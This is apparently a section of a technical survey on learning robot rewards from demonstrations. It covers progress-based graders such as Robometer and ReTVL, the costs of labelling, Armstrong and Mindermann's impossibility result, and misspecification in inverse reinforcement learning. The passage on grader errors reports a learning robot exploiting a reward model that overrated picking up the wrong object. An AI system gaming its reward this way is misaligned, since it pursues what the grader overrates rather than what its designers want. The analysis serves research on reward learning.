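When Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, it had a lower error than the RoboReward model of the same size on RoboReward's own benchmark (0.75 points against 0.85). Robometer's advantage therefore isn't fully explained by its training data or by testing on its own benchmark.

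### Mistakes followed by retries

Progress labels based on elapsed time can rise even during mistakes, and more recordings of the same kind cannot fix this. If someone controlling a robot fumbles a grasp partway through a demonstration, then tries again and finishes the task, Robometer's progress label keeps rising during the fumble because the video as a whole is a success.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu et al., 2026) treats a retry as evidence that something has just gone wrong. A person marks the moment when each correction begins and says whether the demonstration succeeded. The reward model is then trained on pairs of moments, with a loss like T-REX's, on the assumption that the situation worsens just before the mark and improves after it. Pairs close to the mark get the most weight, because it is unclear exactly when a mistake began. Away from the retries, the method still uses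 elapsed time.

Qin and colleagues started from Robometer and trained this method, ReTVL, on 30 marked recordings for each of four real-robot tasks. Robometer rated the moment before a mistake above the moment of the retry in only 8.6% of comparisons, while ReTVL did so in 74.0%. Yet Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.994 with time in clean successes. As with FLORA, scores that closely matched time did not necessarily reflect quality.

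The scores then set how much each short segment of a demonstration counts in imitation learning. A segment whose predicted gain in value is average gets a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0 for gains at least two standard deviations below average and rises to 1 for gains at least two above. Policies trained this way succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 63% when the weights came from a progress model without retry marks and 41% when all segments counted equally. On a separate set of recordings, ReTVL gave an average weight of 0.11 to actions that people had identified as bad, while the progress model gave them 0.54.

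Like GiB, ReTVL keeps the useful parts of a flawed recording, but it needs the marks and the success labels to do so. It also assumes that the correction helps. If a second attempt goes worse than the first, the training pairs wrongly present it as an improvement.

### Where the labelling cost went

Robometer needed little new human labelling. For each data source, someone looked at ten recordings to find where tasks actually ended, which took at most two minutes per source. That is at most 72 minutes for the 36 sources with a published end point. Training took about two days on four H200 GPUs.

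Much of the human work had already gone into the recordings, because operators had produced the successful demonstrations and evaluators had scored thousands of robot trials. Liang and colleagues call many of their failures unlabelled because they lack progress scores, but these recordings still have to be marked as failures for the program to use them. Marks supplied by an automatic judge were often wrong. In one collection marked this way, Liang and colleagues used another vision-language model to look for bad labels and discarded 45% of the recordings.

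Most of the work has therefore moved into pretraining, which benefits everyone who uses the published model. A user still has to test how well the grader works on a new robot and task. Some labelling may also remain even after pretraining on a million recordings, as with ReTVL's 30 marked recordings per task.

### How a grader's errors reach the reward

When a grade is used directly as the reward, the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that the grader overrates. Liang and colleagues saw this happen with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. That score also ended the episode, so the robot learned to repeat the mistake. An exploring robot does many things that no demonstrator did, and graders are least reliable on these. Cameras also miss some failures. For example, Robometer cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

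If the grades are used only to select demonstrations, the learner cannot seek out the grader's errors, but it can still inherit them. Suppose 700 of 1,000 demonstrations are good and 300 are failures. In 100 of the failures the robot picks up the wrong object, and in the other 200 it picks up the right one and drops it. Two graders each misjudge 100 demonstrations. The first errs at random, accepting 630 good demonstrations and 30 failures, about 10 of which involve the wrong object. The second errs only by accepting all 100 demonstrations with the wrong object.

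Both graders are 90% accurate, but they lead to different rewards. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the fitted preference for the right object is ln(650/10) ≈ 4.2 with the first grader and ln(700/100) ≈ 1.9 with the second. An error that a grader repeats affects the reward in the same way as a mistake that many demonstrators share.

### Labelling 1,000 demonstrations or checking a sample

Automatic grades are worth using if the time they save outweighs the harm their errors do. The figures in this example are assumed. A person takes one minute to mark a demonstration as a success or failure and is wrong 3% of the time. An automatic grader takes two hours to set up and is wrong 10% of the time. After setup, the person checks a random sample of 200 demonstrations at the same speed, and these labels replace the automatic ones.

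Labelling everything by hand takes 1,000 minutes and leaves about 30 wrong labels. The automatic route takes 120 + 200 = 320 minutes and leaves about 86, 80 of them among the unchecked demonstrations. It saves 680 minutes but adds 56 errors, so the two routes are equally good when a wrong label does as much harm as losing about 12 minutes of work (680/56). The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for labels that take three minutes each.

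| Grader's error rate | Wrong labels left | Break-even harm per wrong label, one-minute labels | Break-even harm per wrong label, three-minute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 43 minutes | 143 minutes |
| 10% | 86 | 12 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 20% | 166 | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |

If a wrong label does more harm than the break-even figure, labelling by hand takes less time overall. If labelling a demonstration by hand takes one minute, automatic grading saves no time on fewer than 320 demonstrations. The sample gives only a rough estimate of the grader's error rate. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 200 will usually give an estimate between 6% and 14%, and the break-even harm falls from 28 minutes at 6% to 8 minutes at 14%.

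An average error rate also doesn't show whether the grader is making the same error repeatedly. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 demonstrations contain the same unfamiliar mistake and the grader accepts them all. A random sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. A sample of 200 will typically include four, which adds only two percentage points to the measured error rate. The person checking the sample therefore needs to count the errors, look for what they have in common, and then search the remaining 800 demonstrations for the same mistake.

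## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, no algorithm can separate what people want from the mistakes they make using recordings that lack quality labels, however many there are.

Armstrong and Mindermann described behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the observed policy whatever the reward is. They also assumed that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly in every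 state, so watching longer would reveal nothing more.

### A maximiser and a minimiser

Other pairs that fit the behaviour are less contrived. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If p is a perfect maximiser, then −p is a perfect minimiser, and −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

| Route | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 | −3 |
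| Back road | 1 | −1 |
| Through a crowded market | −2 | 2 |

Behaviour alone cannot reveal whether a driver is maximising a reward R or minimising −R, because both lead to the same choices in every city. Either driver would take the motorway, or the back road if the motorway were closed. But an agent that learned −R and then maximised it would take the worst route according to R, such as one through the market.

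Reward ambiguity is milder when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then fixes the reward up to a state-dependent potential, and that observing the person in other environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that a learned reward transfers, even if they do not identify it fully. But no collection of environments separates the maximiser from the minimiser. Pan and colleagues needed expert questions for a small version of this problem, in which good and bad are swapped.

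An agent that acts on such data can do very badly. Suppose it must choose between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If one is worth 1 and the other −1, choosing the wrong one loses 2. The agent cannot tell which is better, so its safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind: whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

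### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Impossibility results like this one often disappear if the learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. For any policy π, they constructed three degenerate pairs that fit it:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
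- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the shortest program for the true pair has 10,000 characters. Adding a line that runs the planner on the reward gives a program for the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If these additions take 100 characters, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 10,100 characters. The same argument applies to any pair that fits, so the degenerate pairs are always within 100 characters of the simplest explanation. Turning the true pair into its negative takes little more than two minus signs. This assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages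 can.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is an unproven conjecture, but the problem remains even if it is false, because the choice between pairs would then depend on a few lines of code and could change with the programming language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

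Looking inside the decision-maker might reveal a reward that behaviour alone cannot. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from its code whether it had evaluated the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested, but human brains have no variable names.

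### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that we can't learn from observation. They point out that people must share some of these, because people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The methods in the earlier sections rely on several kinds of normative assumptions.

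| Assumption | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most demonstrations are good | Identifies the behaviour to learn from | Most people have the wrong goal or make the same mistake |
| Errors are independent | Lets errors average out | People share a bias |
| The type of error is known | Fixes the planner, so the learner can work back to the reward | The model of the error is wrong |
| The reward is known in some tasks | Reveals the planner | People plan differently in the new task |
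| Somebody supplies labels | Adds evidence that does not depend on the demonstrator's planner | The judge makes mistakes |

If people's errors are independent, averaging can separate what they have in common from their individual quirks. But it cannot show whether they all maximise a reward or all minimise its negative. Choosing between these requires something beyond the behaviour, and Zheng, Liu and Ni chose by not allowing negative reliabilities.

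A known type of error can help the learner. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the learner can't tell from its behaviour which one is. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one it is.

The theorem also applies to labels, because an evaluator's answers are behaviour too. An evaluator who always named the worse policy would give the same answers as an accurate evaluator with the opposite preferences. Asking for labels therefore replaces an assumption about how well people act with one about how well they judge. The second assumption is usually safer, because judging a task tends to take less skill than doing it.

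### Biases that look like a different world

People can also misperceive the results of their actions. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns from experience. Suppose two slot machines pay out 80% and 50% of the time, but the user overlooks half of all payouts. To this user, the machines seem to pay out 40% and 25% of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose machines actually pay out 40% and 25% of the time, is just as likely to make any given sequence of choices. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however many choices they observe.

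The same proof applies to a user who mistakes every payout for a failure and vice versa. That user comes to prefer the worse machine, exactly as an unbiased person would if that machine were the better one.

Intervention can sometimes reveal a bias that observation misses. If the observer makes a user's favourite machine fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against existing beliefs, keeps playing. If the user starts out confident enough in the machine, their next choice after a finite number of forced failures reliably shows whether they have this bias. The test cannot identify the user who overlooks payouts, because this user perceives failures as anyone else does. It is not yet known whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias.

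### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested two of the assumptions in the table, known rewards and a demonstrator who is close to optimal. The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that had nonzero rewards. There were six simulated demonstrators. One was optimal. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one of them anticipated future temptation. Another planned only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann model.

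The researchers represented the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. They could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network to fit the behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. They used 8,000 demonstrated policies in two ways:

1. **With known rewards.** They trained the network on 7,000 policies whose rewards were known, then used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000.
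2. **Without known rewards.** They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent in simulated tasks, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 policies.

The table shows how much reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is an average over six demonstrators.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
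|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Assume Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards, no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Assume near-optimal behaviour, exact planning | 96% | 48% |

Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, learning the planner did better than either fixed assumption. Much of this advantage came from not needing to know whether the demonstrator was noisy. Someone who knew could have chosen the right assumption each time and scored 87% and 85%, almost as much as the method without known rewards. The last row shows the drawback of using a neural network. On the six demonstrators without noise, an exact planning algorithm with a slightly wrong assumption did better than a learned planner, even though five of the six were biased.

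The version without a near-optimal start illustrates the theorem most clearly in practice. It was the best at predicting the demonstrators' moves in new grids, with 72% accuracy for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 64% after a near-optimal start. But choosing a method by how well it predicts behaviour would have meant choosing the one that inferred the worst rewards. This version scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its rewards contained no information about what any of them wanted.

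*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the reward of any state directly from a set of trajectories, without modelling the planner. The training data come from tasks with known rewards. If people in those tasks always moved away from what they wanted, the network would learn to treat movement away from an object as a sign of wanting it. It can learn from gestures in the same way, even though pointing at a cup does not fetch it.

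Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. It came close to the maximum score on the 2019 grid benchmark, and it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations in simulated robot-arm tasks. The guarantee holds only if the behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in training, so a network trained on short-sighted people is not guaranteed to interpret overconfident people correctly.

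### Which wrong models still give the right reward

Most IRL programs assume a fixed model of behaviour, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They counted an error as harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

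A learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour gets the optimal policies right whenever the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others. It gets the whole ranking of policies right only if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, though the learner can assume the wrong inverse temperature. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in that assumption, whether the goal is to recover the optimal policies or the whole ranking.

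Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three actions with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, picking them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 gives the second action a reward 1.61 below the first, and the third a reward only 0.22 below it. An agent using these learned rewards correctly prefers the first action, but if that action becomes unavailable, it will pick the third, whose true reward is the lowest.

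According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum-entropy reward that explains it. This reward reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly even if the person acted for other reasons, so a perfect fit does not show that the reward is correct.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a demonstrator's reliability harms reward learning. A wrong inverse temperature can still be harmless, because the harm they found arises when the learner has few demonstrations or a prior that favours rewards of a certain size.

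A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose Φ assigns a number to every state, and we add 0.94Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. This does not affect the behaviour of a person who discounts by 0.94, because the additions cancel from one step to the next. For an agent that discounts by 0.95, they leave a remainder of −0.01Φ(next state). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the agent receives a penalty of 10 for entering it. We cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether the reward contains the addition, yet the agent may act very differently if it does.

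Skalse and Abate showed in their 2024 work on sensitivity that this can happen no matter how close the two discount factors are, and that the true and learned rewards can be nearly unrelated. Small errors in the model of how actions change the world can have the same effect. Restricting the learner to a narrower class of reward functions might prevent these failures, but only if the class includes the true reward.

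They also proved that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, a small error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more. A measurement error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The measure of distance between rewards ignores their overall scale, so it counts this as a complete reversal even when the options differ very little in value.

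### When small errors stay small

Hong and Bhatia, with Anca Dragan, constructed an even more extreme case. An action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more reward. The learner sees one action, such as 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people who prefer low numbers are also unusually attracted to a tiny interval around 0.99. This barely changes their overall behaviour because the interval is so narrow, but it makes the recorded action far more likely to have come from one of them, so the learner's estimate is about as wrong as it could be.

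The construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be, and Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. To rule it out, they assume strong log-concavity, a condition on how action probabilities respond to the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

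(2 / c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c at 2 and D at 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1. Halving that limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The bound also applies to a wrong discount factor, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's result. Hong and colleagues derive it by assuming that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate use. Hong and colleagues' formula for D is also very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, it allows a divergence of about 27, whereas a model that chose actions at random would diverge from any demonstrator by at most 1.4.

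### Whether weak assumptions are enough

The experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators in grid worlds, and in a lunar landing game they simulated demonstrators who misjudged the engine or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the researchers adjusted the learner's model from near-optimal play towards the way these people played.

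This is the most direct evidence that an approximate model of real people can be good enough. It is also an easy case, because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. With so few possible rewards, most of the ambiguities described in this section cannot arise.

Other results suggest that learners may not need a detailed theory of human error. In the 2019 grid experiments, starting the planner near optimality was enough to raise the score from 3% to 86%, even though most of the demonstrators were biased. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes only that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. Apart from estimation error, the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own slightly mistaken reward would.

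Weaker assumptions about the demonstrator also let a learner infer less about the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still improving. If the learner assumes only that the demonstrators' average loss shrinks towards zero, it can find the preferred action in each state but not how much better that action is. Assuming Boltzmann behaviour gives error bounds on the full reward.

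Even the assumption that people choose the best action more often than any other fails when they share a bias, as when all drivers follow too closely. Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps the learner imitate. A robot that learns to stack cups from a slightly wrong reward may still stack them, and anyone can check whether it does. When the goal is to learn what people want, there is often no such check, so an error in the assumptions can go unnoticed.
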